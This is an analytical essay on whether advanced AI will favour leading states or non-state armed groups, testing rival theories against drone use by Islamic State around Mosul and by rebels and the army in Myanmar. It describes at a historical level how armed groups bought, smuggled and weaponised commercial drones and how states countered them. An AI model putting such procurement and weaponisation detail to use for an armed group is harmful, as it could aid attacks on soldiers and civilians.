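# Will Advanced AI Strengthen Leading States or Armed Groups? The Evidence from Drones

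## Two predictions about AI and military power, and how to test them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is changing how armed forces find targets, steer aircraft and plan operations. Some of the software is purely military, but much of it comes from companies that build general-purpose systems for civilian customers, and almost anyone can use those systems. Analysts disagree about who will gain military power as a result. Some expect the states that lead in AI, now the United States and China, to pull further ahead. Others expect the technology to become cheap and spread to non-state armed groups, which are organised forces that do not belong to a government, such as rebel armies, terrorist organisations and drug cartels.

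Both sides cite evidence from drones, which are aircraft that fly without a crew on board. *Democratizing Harm* (Kreps 2021) reported that more than 100 militaries had used drones, armed or unarmed, in the twenty years after the United States first flew them in battle in 2001. It also cited a count of 440 cases in which non-state actors attacked with armed drones, nearly all of them after August 2016. So a technology that began with one rich state reached that state's enemies within two decades, in a much cheaper form. It is much harder to establish whether drones left those enemies stronger against the states they were fighting.

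### The predictions in their strongest forms

Entrenchment means a lead that lasts or grows because those ahead gain more from a technology than those behind. The case for it starts with compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much work AI chips can do together, and China 15 per cent. According to Segal, the followers would never catch up if building new models continued to require enormous amounts of energy, compute and capital, and the models became good enough at AI research to improve themselves.

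The strong form of the prediction assumes that both conditions are likely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements of this view, which it calls the "dominance doctrine", and sets out its steps. In this view, AI systems take over most AI research. How fast a developer progresses then depends on how good its existing systems are, so the leader also moves faster, and even a small lead grows. The leader then turns its systems to weapons, missile defence and cyberattack, until it can disarm its rivals with little effort or risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay series *Situational Awareness* is the best-known version, thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes more guardedly that a temporary lead could become a durable one. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors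 suggest that a state that alone had superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs.

The opponent in these passages is China or some other rival state. If the doctrine is right, it should hold even more strongly against an insurgent army with no data centres. But armed groups could still close some of the gap with ordinary states while the United States and China pull further ahead of both.

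The opposite prediction is diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who had it first to others. Kreps, a political scientist writing for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argues for it by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme needs large sums, scarce materials and specialised science, and the states that have the technology guard it. AI needs less capital and less specialised knowledge, some of its algorithms are free to copy, and private firms and universities develop most of it for civilian use. Kreps concludes that AI is a much greater proliferation threat than nuclear weapons were, that it could give armed groups asymmetric advantages over states, and that their increased use of drones and AI-enabled autonomy is "almost inevitable". Kreps allows for an exception when the technology comes from a military rather than a commercial developer, because a group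 then has to steal it or find a supplier.

A more recent version rests on open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish that file, but the companies behind most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, do not. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, argues that open models, though weaker, are good enough for terrorists, because a group that means to attack civilians worries much less than a state about software choosing the wrong targets and so can use cruder tools. Fishman co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, and discloses the interest. Fishman also concedes that states have "innumerable advantages" in developing AI, and that tools of this kind may not yet shift the front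 in Ukraine, where both sides hide well and use countermeasures. The prediction is more about attacks on soft targets than about who wins wars.

Some writers leave both outcomes open. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) says the result depends on the barriers to entry. If they are high, most countries would depend on the few that control frontier AI. If they are low, smaller states and perhaps armed groups could obtain capabilities that now take a superpower's resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could concentrate power within and between countries, and that a non-state actor might build an automated military from scratch.

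### Absolute and relative capability

"Gaining power" here can mean an increase in absolute capability, which is what an actor can do, or in relative capability, which is what it can do compared with its opponent.

Suppose a rebel group can carry out 10 effective strikes a month and the army it is fighting can carry out 100. After both adopt AI, the group can carry out 20 and the army 300. The group is more dangerous than before, but it is also further behind. The army's lead has grown from 90 strikes a month to 280, and the ratio from ten to one to fifteen to one. Someone who believes in diffusion can correctly cite the doubling of the group's strikes, and someone who believes in entrenchment can correctly cite the change in the ratio.

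The result also depends on whether we measure the difference in strikes or the ratio. If the group had gone from 10 strikes to 40 while the army went from 100 to 200, the difference would still have grown, from 90 to 160, but the ratio would have halved to five to one. It isn't obvious which measure a commander should care about. A rebel army that wants to hold a town against attack probably has to worry about the difference. One that only needs to survive until the government tires of the war may not need to match the government's army on either measure.

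Defences reduce the number of strikes that succeed. If the army in the first example also buys equipment that stops three out of four of the group's drones, the group's 20 strikes fall to 5, half as many as it managed before it had any AI.

The same software often helps both sides. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to extremist propaganda, recruitment and planning while also strengthening counterterrorism tools. Falling prices also help both sides, by letting latecomers in and letting leaders buy more. Absolute capability still matters, because a city that has to protect a stadium must deal with whatever a group can do, however far the group lags behind the state.

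### Large drones and small ones

Much of the older literature on "drone warfare" is about medium-altitude long-endurance drones, which armed groups do not fly. These aircraft, such as the US Predator and its successor, the Reaper, can circle over an area for many hours, watch it and fire missiles. They weigh more than 600 kilograms, and their crews need satellite links to fly them at long range.

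Most of the drones that armed groups buy or build are far smaller. A commercial drone is a small uncrewed aircraft sold to civilians, usually a quadcopter, which has four rotors. A pilot flies an FPV (first-person-view) drone using live video from its camera, often straight into the target. One-way attack drones also explode when they reach the target, and some can fly hundreds of kilometres or more.

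Most small drones depend on radio, so a defender can jam them by drowning out the signals that connect them to their pilots or to navigation satellites. AI can help drones overcome jamming through terminal guidance, which is software that steers a drone through the last stretch to a target that a person has marked. The drone can then arrive even after the pilot has lost contact.

### Theories with checkable predictions

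Political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains the spread of a military innovation by how much money and organisational change it requires. The financial requirement depends on what each unit costs and whether there is a civilian market to drive the price down. The organisational requirement depends on how far a force must change its idea of its main task, and who loses status as a result. Horowitz's usual example is the aircraft carrier. Britain's navy invented it in 1918 but valued battleships most, and at first used carrier aircraft as spotters for their guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to the battleship and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy them and failed.

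How an innovation affects the balance of power depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. If it is expensive but fits easily into existing habits, rich states adopt it and keep their lead. If it requires heavy reorganisation, even a rich state can fail to adopt it, and power can shift. If it is cheap and easy to adopt, everyone soon has it and being first brings little advantage.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies this to narrow AI, meaning systems for one set task. The drones in the article are large military ones, and the actors are states. The cost of AI differs by stage, because training a model takes a great deal of computing hardware while running the finished model takes far less. Horowitz therefore gives two scenarios. If military uses grow out of commercial AI, they will spread fast and first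 movers will gain little. If the uses that matter most have no civilian counterpart (software that manages a whole battle is the main candidate), they will be hard to copy, and competition will stay among powers such as the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz does not choose between them in the article, but leans towards the first in a separate essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, which expects AI's general-purpose character to limit first-mover advantages in most applications. Horowitz (2018) also doubts the premise of the dominance doctrine, finding it unlikely that one country could get far enough ahead in general AI to lock in its lead before others caught up.

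The 2018 article doesn't discuss rebels, but the organisational half of its theory suggests that they could adopt drones more easily than established militaries. Younger forces with a looser idea of their task should find it easier to adopt disruptive technology, and a rebel army has no fighter pilots whose careers a drone would threaten. The US military does have such pilots, and it declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Horowitz treats this as a case of bureaucratic resistance. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, still finds eight bottlenecks to adoption there, using autonomous drones as the case study. Under this theory, a leading state could therefore have the best AI and use it poorly.

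Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that drones are hard both to produce and to use. They say that producing advanced weapons takes laboratories, test sites and accumulated know-how that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries, and that using them takes organisation and infrastructure. They tested both claims on surveillance drones, uncrewed combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive on it. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt these systems.

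Writing for a wider audience in The Diplomat that year, the Gillis concluded that only "the most advanced and wealthiest countries" would field drones able to affect the global distribution of military power. They wrote that counting a country's drones without the support behind them was like counting trains without looking at the railway. France had spent some fifteen years trying to imitate American and Israeli surveillance drones before it gave up in 2013 and bought the Reaper. The Gillis gave armed groups only a few lines, granting that they had no need of sophisticated aircraft but arguing that mortars and car bombs were far more cost-effective than drones, and that rifle fire or off-the-shelf software could defeat most drones anyway.

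Parts of this argument soon became outdated. The Gillis offered Turkey as an example of a country that could not build its own Predator, but five years later Kreps described growing Turkish drone exports and the drones' use in combat in Libya, Syria and the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. Armed groups that simply bought quadcopters have challenged the remark about mortars and car bombs even more. But the main claim was about advanced aircraft and the global balance of power, and the use of quadcopters to drop bombs does not refute it.

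Few organisations have the facilities and experience to train a frontier AI model, just as few can build a Reaper. Unlike a Reaper, however, a model with open weights can be downloaded by anyone, so this first barrier falls for those content with a published model. The second barrier, organisation and infrastructure, remains. An analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares an open model to a free recipe that still requires a kitchen, because turning it into a tool for recognising targets or supporting decisions takes long experimentation and a steady supply of compute. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) adds practical skill, such as knowing how to operate under fire and evade countermeasures, which people pick up in war zones and cannot get from open AI tools. It judges that human skill, rather than AI knowledge, has so far passed from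 war zones to other violent groups.

The Gillis and Horowitz study who can adopt a weapon, while *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara, both Gillis and two co-authors, examines what a weapon achieves against an opponent who fights back. The paper disputes three popular claims: that drones slip past air defences and so favour the attacker, that they are cheap and so favour the weak, and that they make close combat unnecessary. It argues that air warfare since at least the 1960s has been a contest between hiding and finding, in which whatever the enemy detects is likely to be destroyed, and that this applies to drones as it does to other aircraft. Jamming and air defences stop them, they need costly supporting equipment and skilled crews, and troops on the ground can still conceal themselves. The paper tests this argument against Libya in 2019–2020, Syria from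 2011 to 2021, and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where air defences, jamming equipment and the skill of the troops all varied. It concludes that drones did not cancel the existing differences in military strength.

A footnote limits the study to medium-altitude long-endurance drones, so it is unclear how much of it applies to quadcopters. Jamming works on small drones too, but quadcopters need no satellite link or airbase, so the argument that drones depend on expensive support is weaker for them. Extended to AI, the theory implies that better software improves both hiding and finding, and that it benefits the side that already has the sensors, air defences and trained people to use it, which would usually be the state. Calcara and colleagues add that a regional or great power could rebalance a drone-heavy war by giving a local ally air defences, jamming equipment and skilled personnel,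 so a weak actor's success may depend more on its allies than on its drones.

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, argues in *Power to the People* (2020) that the spread of robotics, autonomous systems and AI gives ordinary people means of violence that states used to monopolise. Her theory of lethal empowerment distinguishes closed innovation, where a state or an elite restricts access to a technology, from open innovation, where the public can buy it, change it and find new uses for it. Violent groups adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, portable and useful for many purposes. In a review of the book, *ISSF Roundtable XII-14*, Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) discuss its two historical cases, dynamite and the AK-47 rifle. Alfred Nobel sold dynamite to mines and railways. It was too unstable for army artillery but ideal for anarchists and revolutionaries, and governments hesitated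 to restrict it because industry wanted it. The AK-47 shows that a closed technology can become open because its owner decides that giving it away is worth more than keeping it secret. The Soviet Union kept the rifle secret at first, then gave it to allies as a form of currency, and within a few years factories from Egypt to China were making it.

Cronin's evidence on relative power is weaker. Rebels won 34.9 per cent of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949 and 55 per cent after 1950, and Cronin counts the rifle as one important cause among several. But the European empires broke up and two superpowers armed each other's enemies during the same decades, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the change the rifle caused. Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, objects that the theory treats states as orderly and outsiders as dangerous, and overlooks how technology also enables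 states to do harm. Her objection also matters for the balance of power, because a theory about which technologies small groups adopt does not measure what their opponents gain over the same period.

The drones in Cronin's book are small and include quadcopters. According to Law and colleagues, Cronin expects armed groups to use autonomous and semi-autonomous systems but thinks they are unlikely to obtain or adopt full AI. This prediction is more modest than the book's subtitle, *How Open Technological Innovation is Arming Tomorrow's Terrorists*, might suggest. The book predates capable open-weight models, and by its own criteria a powerful model that is free to download and easy to alter would count as open innovation.

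### Four questions for each case

These theories disagree less than their titles imply, because they concern different machines and often use different definitions of power. Four questions make it possible to compare them on the same conflict.

1. What did the actor gain, and how late? If diffusion is right, armed groups should get a useful version soon after the first users. If entrenchment is right, they should get it late, or get it when the leaders have already moved on to something better.
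2. Which complements did it need? Complements are whatever a technology requires to be useful in war: parts, money, training, data, organisation. Horowitz and the Gillis expect these to hold most actors back even where the device itself is cheap. Cronin's theory leads one to expect that groups will find uses for it with little support.
3. How did the opponent answer? Calcara and colleagues would look here for jamming, air defence and concealment, and for whether the state could afford more of them than the group could overcome.
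4. Who was relatively stronger afterwards? Possible signs are territory won or lost, the army's freedom to move, and what each side had to spend to get its results.

The two predictions differ on timing, which the first question tests, and on relative power, which the fourth tests. The fourth is the hardest to answer because a group may also gain ground when a foreign government arms it, when it finds allies or when the army is exhausted, and in most wars several of these happen together. A new weapon also often works best before the other side has adapted, so each case needs at least two assessments, one soon after the group begins to use the technology and another after its opponent has had time to respond. If relative gains lasted until the second assessment in case after case, that would be strong evidence against entrenchment, at least for armed groups. If the gains had regularly vanished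 by then, diffusion would still be true of absolute capability, but Kreps's claim that AI could give armed groups an advantage over states would be doubtful.

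## Islamic State's drones in Iraq and Syria, and the spread that followed

Islamic State is a jihadist organisation that in 2014 captured much of northern Iraq and eastern Syria, including the Iraqi city of Mosul, and declared a caliphate there. Over the next three years it built the first large drone programme run by an armed group, mostly from products sold to hobbyists. Its enemies were a US-led coalition and the Iraqi and Kurdish forces the coalition supported. They had far more money and complete control of the sky at the heights where jets fly.

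Other groups had flown armed drones before Islamic State did. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) dates the first recorded attack to 2006, when Hezbollah sent three drones from Lebanon towards Israel and Israeli fighter jets shot them all down. Iran sponsored Hezbollah's drones and the training to fly them, whereas Speckhard and AbiNajm, of the International Center for the Study of Violent Extremism, know of no evidence that any state helped Islamic State improve its drones. Islamic State is therefore a better test of whether a group can acquire the technology without a state's help.

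### Buying the drones and organising their use

*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) gives the fullest account of the supply chain. Two brothers from Bangladesh, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, ran small technology companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain and used them as fronts. Between October 2014 and August 2015 their network bought drone parts, rocket parts and counter-surveillance equipment from nine companies in the United States and Canada. The purchases appear to have been legal. The network usually paid through PayPal and sometimes used invented names such as Peter Soren. Some sellers posted the goods to Şanlıurfa, a Turkish town about an hour's drive from a Syrian border town that Islamic State held. On one day in March 2015 Sujan placed the same order with one company twelve times, for more than $16,000 in all.

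Rassler, who corresponded with an FBI agent about the case, thinks the group wanted these early parts for a project to counter the drones the United States was using to hunt its members, so they were probably not for bombing. In December 2015 one of those drones killed Sujan near Raqqa, the group's Syrian headquarters, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several associates. But Sobuj opened a new company in Spain and moved on to buying complete commercial drones and the parts for turning them into weapons. Spanish police did not arrest him until September 2017, after the drone campaign had peaked.

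Islamic State probably had other buyers too. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that investigates the sources of weapons found in war zones, traced nine of the group's quadcopters to seven retailers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait, none of which had sold to the brothers in 2014 and 2015. Together with the brothers' suppliers, that makes at least 16 companies in seven countries. Someone bought one of the nine drones from an Indian website in August 2016 and activated it that November, apparently in Britain. Investigators found it soon afterwards in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar.

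Islamic State ran its drone programme as a bureaucracy inside its territory. One of its brigades issued a four-page form for each flight, with pre- and post-flight checklists, space for comments and boxes for the type of mission, including "bombing" and "explosive plane". Fighters were already filling in these forms in 2015, so Rassler concludes that the bombing campaign of winter 2016–17, which seemed sudden, followed at least a year of planning. Holding territory also helped the programme because it gave the group factories, machine tools and captured explosives.

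Besides dropping bombs, Islamic State's drone crews watched enemy positions, filmed propaganda, corrected the aim of mortars and rockets, and guided the drivers of suicide car bombs through Mosul by radio or telephone. People flew all the drones by remote control, and by mid-2018 nobody had documented the group using an autonomous one.

### The battle for Mosul

In October 2016, the month Iraqi forces began their assault on Mosul, a drone with a bomb hidden inside killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. Rassler calls this the group's first killing by drone. A propaganda video in January 2017 showed quadcopters dropping munitions fairly accurately nearly a dozen times. Rassler estimates that at the peak that spring, the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria.

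That rate is hard to reconcile with the totals. Rassler bases it partly on reports of a count by Nick Waters, an open-source investigator. Waters explains in The New Arab's *Killer toys* that his database covers just over 200 attacks in 2017 and draws only on images and videos from Islamic State, which had no reason to publish its failures. The United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), a joint project with Conflict Armament Research, cites 338 reports of the group using drones between September 2016 and February 2018, 262 of them involving offensive action. Haugstvedt attributes 257 attacks to the group in all. Three months at 100 attacks a month would exceed both the 262 and the 257, so either the peak was very short or public records miss many of the attacks.

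Casualty figures are rougher still. Rassler reports that military officials believed the drone bombs had killed more than a dozen people and injured dozens more. But in February 2017 a surgeon in Mosul estimated that one hospital was receiving at least ten patients a day with injuries from drone attacks, which would come to more than a hundred in two weeks. The surgeon may have been describing a short, bad spell, or the official figures may have left out many civilians. On any of these numbers, drones caused a small share of the deaths in a battle that killed thousands.

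The drones had a larger effect on how the army moved. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said that on one day in early 2017 the Iraqi effort "nearly came to a screeching halt". Seventy drones flew over 24 hours, up to 12 of them overhead at once, and the troops could only shoot at them with small arms. Chovil (2018), whose unit fought in the battle, gives a similar account of the opening of the assault on west Mosul in *Air Superiority Under 2000 Feet*. Planners had not expected a serious threat from drones, although drones had already attacked troops in the east of the city. Some officers counted more than 30 in a day over one military complex, and for a few days the drones held back Iraq's Counter-Terrorism Service, its best assault troops.

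The coalition took several measures against the drones, most of them late. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coalition Downing ISIS Drones in Mosul*, the coalition and its Iraqi partners had brought down almost a dozen drones by the time of one briefing during the battle. The coalition also tried to impose an electronic no-fly zone for commercial drones over the whole city, but Islamic State reportedly got around it. In April 2017 DJI, the largest commercial drone manufacturer, changed its software to stop its drones from flying over large parts of Iraq and Syria. That summer US aircraft bombed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders who, according to US officials, obtained, armed and distributed the drones. The Pentagon also began a $700 million programme to develop jammers, lasers, nets and other defences.

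By September 2017, reported sightings had fallen to seven a month, about eleven months after the first killing and perhaps half a year after the peak. We can't say how much of the fall was due to countermeasures, because Islamic State was losing its territory at the same time. It lost Mosul in July and Raqqa in October, along with the workshops and launch sites there. The U.S. Air Force's *Miniature Menace* adds that the group's defeat deprived it of its connections, its funding and its ability to acquire drones.

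The drones clearly did not change who won. They delayed the Iraqi army by some days and considerably hurt its morale. Islamic State contested the lowest few hundred metres of the sky for a while, but it could do nothing about the coalition aircraft that kept bombing from higher up. A RAND Corporation study of the air war, which Small Wars Journal (2021) summarised, concluded that airpower played a pivotal role in the campaign against the group.

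### How far drones spread

The idea of arming commercial drones persisted after Islamic State's caliphate collapsed. In October 2017 Mexican authorities arrested four men in the state of Guanajuato who had a rifle and a commercial drone carrying an explosive. Several organisations have since tried to count the groups that use drones, and their results differ widely.

The United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism cites two counts of armed groups with drones. A UN human rights expert reported in 2020 that at least 20 armed groups had obtained drones, armed or unarmed, and a later review by the political scientists Chávez and Swed estimated that 65 criminal, insurgent or terrorist organisations had them. *What's driving conflict today* (2025), by ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence around the world, counts 469. That figure covers every insurgent group, militia, gang or cartel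 that used a drone in an attack at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. It is much larger than the other two even though it excludes groups that use drones only for surveillance. Part of the difference is real growth. The rest probably comes from what each compiler treats as a separate group. ACLED found armed groups operating drones in at least 17 countries in 2025, so many of the 469 must be small units in the same few wars. A group that crashed one quadcopter into a police station in 2022 also counts the same as the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that has attacked oil facilities and shipping.

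Counts of attacks avoid that last problem but have others. Haugstvedt's dataset covers 1,122 attacks by non-state groups from 2006 to 2023. An earlier version, in Haugstvedt and Jacobsen's *Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies* (2020), had 440, the figure that Kreps cited. The yearly totals fluctuate. There were 252 attacks in 2017, almost all from Islamic State's defence of Mosul and Raqqa, 35 in 2018, and, after several uneven years, 265 in 2023. By then the attackers were mainly Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and militias with ties to Iran. Haugstvedt attributes only 257 attacks to Islamic State over the whole period, so it must have carried out very few after 2017.

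Haugstvedt's dataset includes only incidents with a date, place and target that others can verify, which keeps its numbers low. It has 22 attacks in Mexico up to 2023. NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, found 221 attacks there between 2021 and 2025, which killed 77 people, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). ACLED's *Drones reshape war Colombia deaths and injuries mount* reports that ACLED recorded 149 drone attacks in Colombia in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded 333. Both counts rise steeply from almost nothing in 2023, so the trend is more reliable than either total.

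The outcomes of the attacks are more informative about power. Across Haugstvedt's full dataset, defenders intercepted 37.3 per cent of attacks, up from 21 per cent in the 2020 version. If the coding of the older cases stayed about the same, defenders must have stopped nearly half of the attacks added since. Many of these newer attacks used long-range Houthi drones against Saudi Arabia, Israel or warships, all of which have good air defences, so the increase does not mean that quadcopters became easier to shoot down. The attacks also killed fewer people than the headlines suggest, with an average of 0.79 deaths per attack where a figure was available. That average falls to about 0.5 without two strikes, on a camp in Yemen and a military college in Syria, that also involved missiles.

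### How groups get them

The United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism sent all member states a questionnaire for its 2024 report, and 21 had answered by February 2023. Fourteen said that armed groups had bought or tried to buy commercial drones or parts. Eleven reported smuggling, ten reported that groups built or modified their own drones, and eight reported supply by a foreign state. Fewer reported theft or battlefield capture. States named 2.6 routes on average, so most groups probably do not rely on a single route. The answers are voluntary, unverified and unrepresentative, and they mix attempts with successes, so they are some evidence of which routes exist but little evidence of how much passes along each.

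Most states that responded to the UN see armed groups buying drones, but Haugstvedt's dataset suggests that state backing matters more. A few groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9 per cent of all the attacks in it, and the Houthis alone carried out 431.

Armed groups also learn from each other, including how to use a quadcopter in battle, which its instructions don't cover. A third of the states had seen armed groups cooperate to obtain drones. The UN report cites a statistical study by Chávez and Swed, which found that the best predictor of a group adopting drones is having ties to another group that already uses them.

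### What Islamic State gained

Islamic State was dropping bombs from drones about fifteen years after the United States first fired missiles from one, but only three or four years after good consumer quadcopters became available. It was ahead of its enemies in using quadcopters this way. Rassler notes that Iraqi security forces were among the first to copy the method, and they were doing so by April 2017. For a few months the technology was spreading from the armed group to the state. Neither of the two predictions would lead us to expect this.

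A handful of people can fly a quadcopter, but 60 or more attacks a month took substantial complements: purchasing agents on several continents, workshops, trained pilots, a reporting system and a city to launch from. This fits Horowitz and the Gillis better than it fits Cronin, at least for a campaign on that scale. Single attacks need much less, as the long list of small groups in ACLED's count suggests. Money was the smallest obstacle. According to documents from Mosul, the group spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, while the Pentagon's programme alone cost $700 million, although that money was also meant to counter Iran, China and others. By that measure, Islamic State made its opponent spend far more than it spent itself, though the opponent could afford it.

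Drones improved Islamic State's position relative to its opponents in February 2017, but that gain was gone by September. This is the pattern Calcara and colleagues would expect, and it counts against the idea that drones gave the group a lasting advantage over the states fighting it. However, the group was under siege by a superpower's air force, and those are close to the worst conditions for any weapon. An armed group might keep its advantage much longer against a poorer army with no coalition to bomb the group's workshops.

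The Islamic State case does not affect the main claim of the Gillis' 2016 prediction, which was about advanced military drones, but their brief remarks about armed groups held up less well. Rifle fire was the only defence available on the day the Iraqi advance almost stopped, and it was not enough. The Gillis had also treated mortars and car bombs as better value than drones, but Islamic State used drones to aim its mortars and guide its car bombs. They may still be right about killing power, because the drone attacks caused an average of about half a death each, far fewer than a large car bomb can cause. They expected this limitation to keep armed groups from using drones, but within ten years ACLED had counted 469 groups that used them.

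## Myanmar: rebel drones and the army's recovery

Myanmar's war is a better test than Islamic State's of how long an armed group can keep an advantage, because Myanmar's rebels have fought an ordinary army rather than a superpower's air force. In February 2021 the army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi, then killed hundreds of people while crushing the protests that followed. Young people who fled the crackdown formed local militias. Most belong loosely to the People's Defence Forces (PDF), the armed wing of the shadow National Unity Government. They fought alongside ethnic armies that had sought autonomy for decades. According to *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026), the army had 350,000 personnel, more than all its opponents combined. It also had oil and gas revenues, and Chinese and Russian jets that most rebels could not shoot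 down.

### How the rebels built a drone force

The new militias had few rifles and sometimes almost no ammunition. They began with homemade bombs and within months turned to drones. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates their first drone strike to December 2021, in the central region of Sagaing. The militias used photography quadcopters and larger crop-spraying drones, which some farmers in Myanmar already owned. Arnold describes fighters ordering drones online, bringing them over the Thai or Chinese border, and learning from videos and downloaded manuals. The groups posted footage of their attacks on social media, which helped them raise money, some of it from Myanmar people abroad.

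Specialist drone units soon appeared. Two of them, Federal Wings and Cloud Wings, work with ethnic Karen rebels near Thailand. A group called Shar Htoo Waw trains and supplies other drone units. An agricultural drone suitable for combat cost about $3,000 in 2023.

ACLED recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups in over 600 places between December 2021 and mid-2025. The real number of strikes must be much higher, because ACLED counts all the strikes on one place in one day as a single event and files strikes that happen during a battle under battles.

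Until mid-2023, the drones helped the militias survive and push the army out of parts of the countryside. But the militias still couldn't take well-defended towns, because most groups lacked ammunition, artillery and a common command.

### Operation 1027

That changed on 27 October 2023, when three ethnic armies calling themselves the Three Brotherhood Alliance attacked the army across northern Shan State, on the Chinese border. They were among the country's best-armed rebels, but ceasefires had kept them largely inactive since the coup. They had spent months buying drones in bulk from Chinese shops, and PDF fighters experienced in using them joined the offensive. Arnold estimates that the rebels' drones dropped more than 20,000 bombs on army positions during the operation, flying in swarms over several places at once. According to ACLED, a soldier who retreated from one battle said that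 bombs fell "one batch after another like rain".

Other groups then attacked elsewhere. In the first eight months of 2024 the resistance took nearly a hundred towns, and by the end of the year it held over 40 per cent of the country.

Drones gave the rebels their first way to hit fortified hilltops and garrisons from above. One army officer admitted to AFP, in *Myanmar military adopts anti-junta fighters' drone tactics* (2025), that the army had lost posts "because of bombing by drones". His account deserves more weight than a rebel's would, because he was admitting his own side's losses. But Arnold also lists other causes. The army had been losing men for more than two years, and the three ethnic armies planned well together and used captured artillery in their next attacks. Nobody has compared similar assaults with and without drones, so we can't say how many of the towns would have fallen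 without them.

The drones were less effective against the air force. In November 2024 rebels used 24 of them to attack an air base and an army base in Meiktila, and damaged two aircraft and two weapons factories. According to ACLED, the attack took nearly a year to plan. Arnold finds that such raids were never frequent enough to stop the jets from flying.

### The army buys the same machines

The army was slow to react, apparently not for lack of money. Arnold blames fixed doctrine and centralised purchasing, and suggests that unchallenged control of the air made cheap drones look unnecessary. Horowitz's theory predicts this kind of organisational resistance from an established military. The resistance ended after Operation 1027. Min Zaw Oo, who heads a Myanmar think tank, told Reuters that the army started buying Chinese commercial drones by the thousand in early 2024. Arnold says a first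 batch of 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones came in the middle of that year.

In July 2024 the army set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare, with Chinese and Russian help, to train field units and rewrite tactics. By late 2025 it had access to 19 drone models, according to ACLED figures in The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, 'human waves'* (2025). Some of its improvised drones looked so much like rebel designs that the rebels concluded the army had copied them, but ACLED thinks both sides may have worked from the same foreign plans.

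The army also bought much better jammers. By mid-2025 it had them at almost all its major bases, and they could block more radio channels than most rebel drones could use. One small group in Sagaing told ACLED that it lost seven drones to jamming and went back to fighting on the ground. Richer groups, such as the Kachin Independence Army in the north, could still get drones through the jamming.

An obvious way to counter jamming is to control drones through a thin optical fibre instead of by radio. Arnold found no shift to these drones among Myanmar's rebels, even in 2025, and thinks the rebels had grown complacent. Narang (2025) rates the rebels more highly, writing that drone units on both sides copied most of the technical and tactical developments from the war in Ukraine.

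Myanmar's experience suggests that an armed group may find a military use for a cheap commercial product before the state does, but can't keep the product to itself. Once the state has seen the method work, it can buy more of the same machines, import them legally and add equipment that the group can't get. The group's lead lasts only until the state reacts. Myanmar's state could easily afford the drones. At the prices the rebels were paying, 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones would cost between $6 million and $19 million, while Russia alone supplied more than $400 million of arms in the two years after the coup.

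While the army bought drones in bulk, the rebels were getting fewer. In September 2024 a deputy minister from Myanmar asked China to stop drones and parts from reaching the rebels, and that November China began to clamp down. By mid-2025 an agricultural drone cost the rebels about $6,250, roughly twice the 2023 price. Part of the increase came from inflation and the fall of Myanmar's currency, and part from closed border crossings, which forced smugglers onto longer routes. China also pressed ethnic armies along its border to stop supplying ammunition to other rebels, which hurt the PDF badly because those armies were its main suppliers.

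By May 2025 ACLED had recorded about 570 drone strikes by the army and 2,100 by the rebels, but the army was closing the gap quickly. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) reported that experts and rebel fighters thought the resistance might already be behind. By early 2026 the army was carrying out more strikes than the rebels. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* gives a tally to 25 February of 55 drone strikes, 40 by the army and 12 by the PDF. The two organisations count differently and the second sample is small, so the shift towards the army is more certain than its size.

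### What retook the towns

ISP-Myanmar's *Nine Percent of Lost Territories Recaptured by the MAF* (2026) gives the clearest measure of the army's recovery. The army lost 101 towns after the coup and had retaken 22 of them, more than a fifth, by June 2026. But it had regained only about 24,000 square kilometres, or 8.86 per cent of the land it had lost. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta's Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns* has slightly different totals and records three towns retaken in 2024, nine in 2025 and five in the first four and a half months of 2026.

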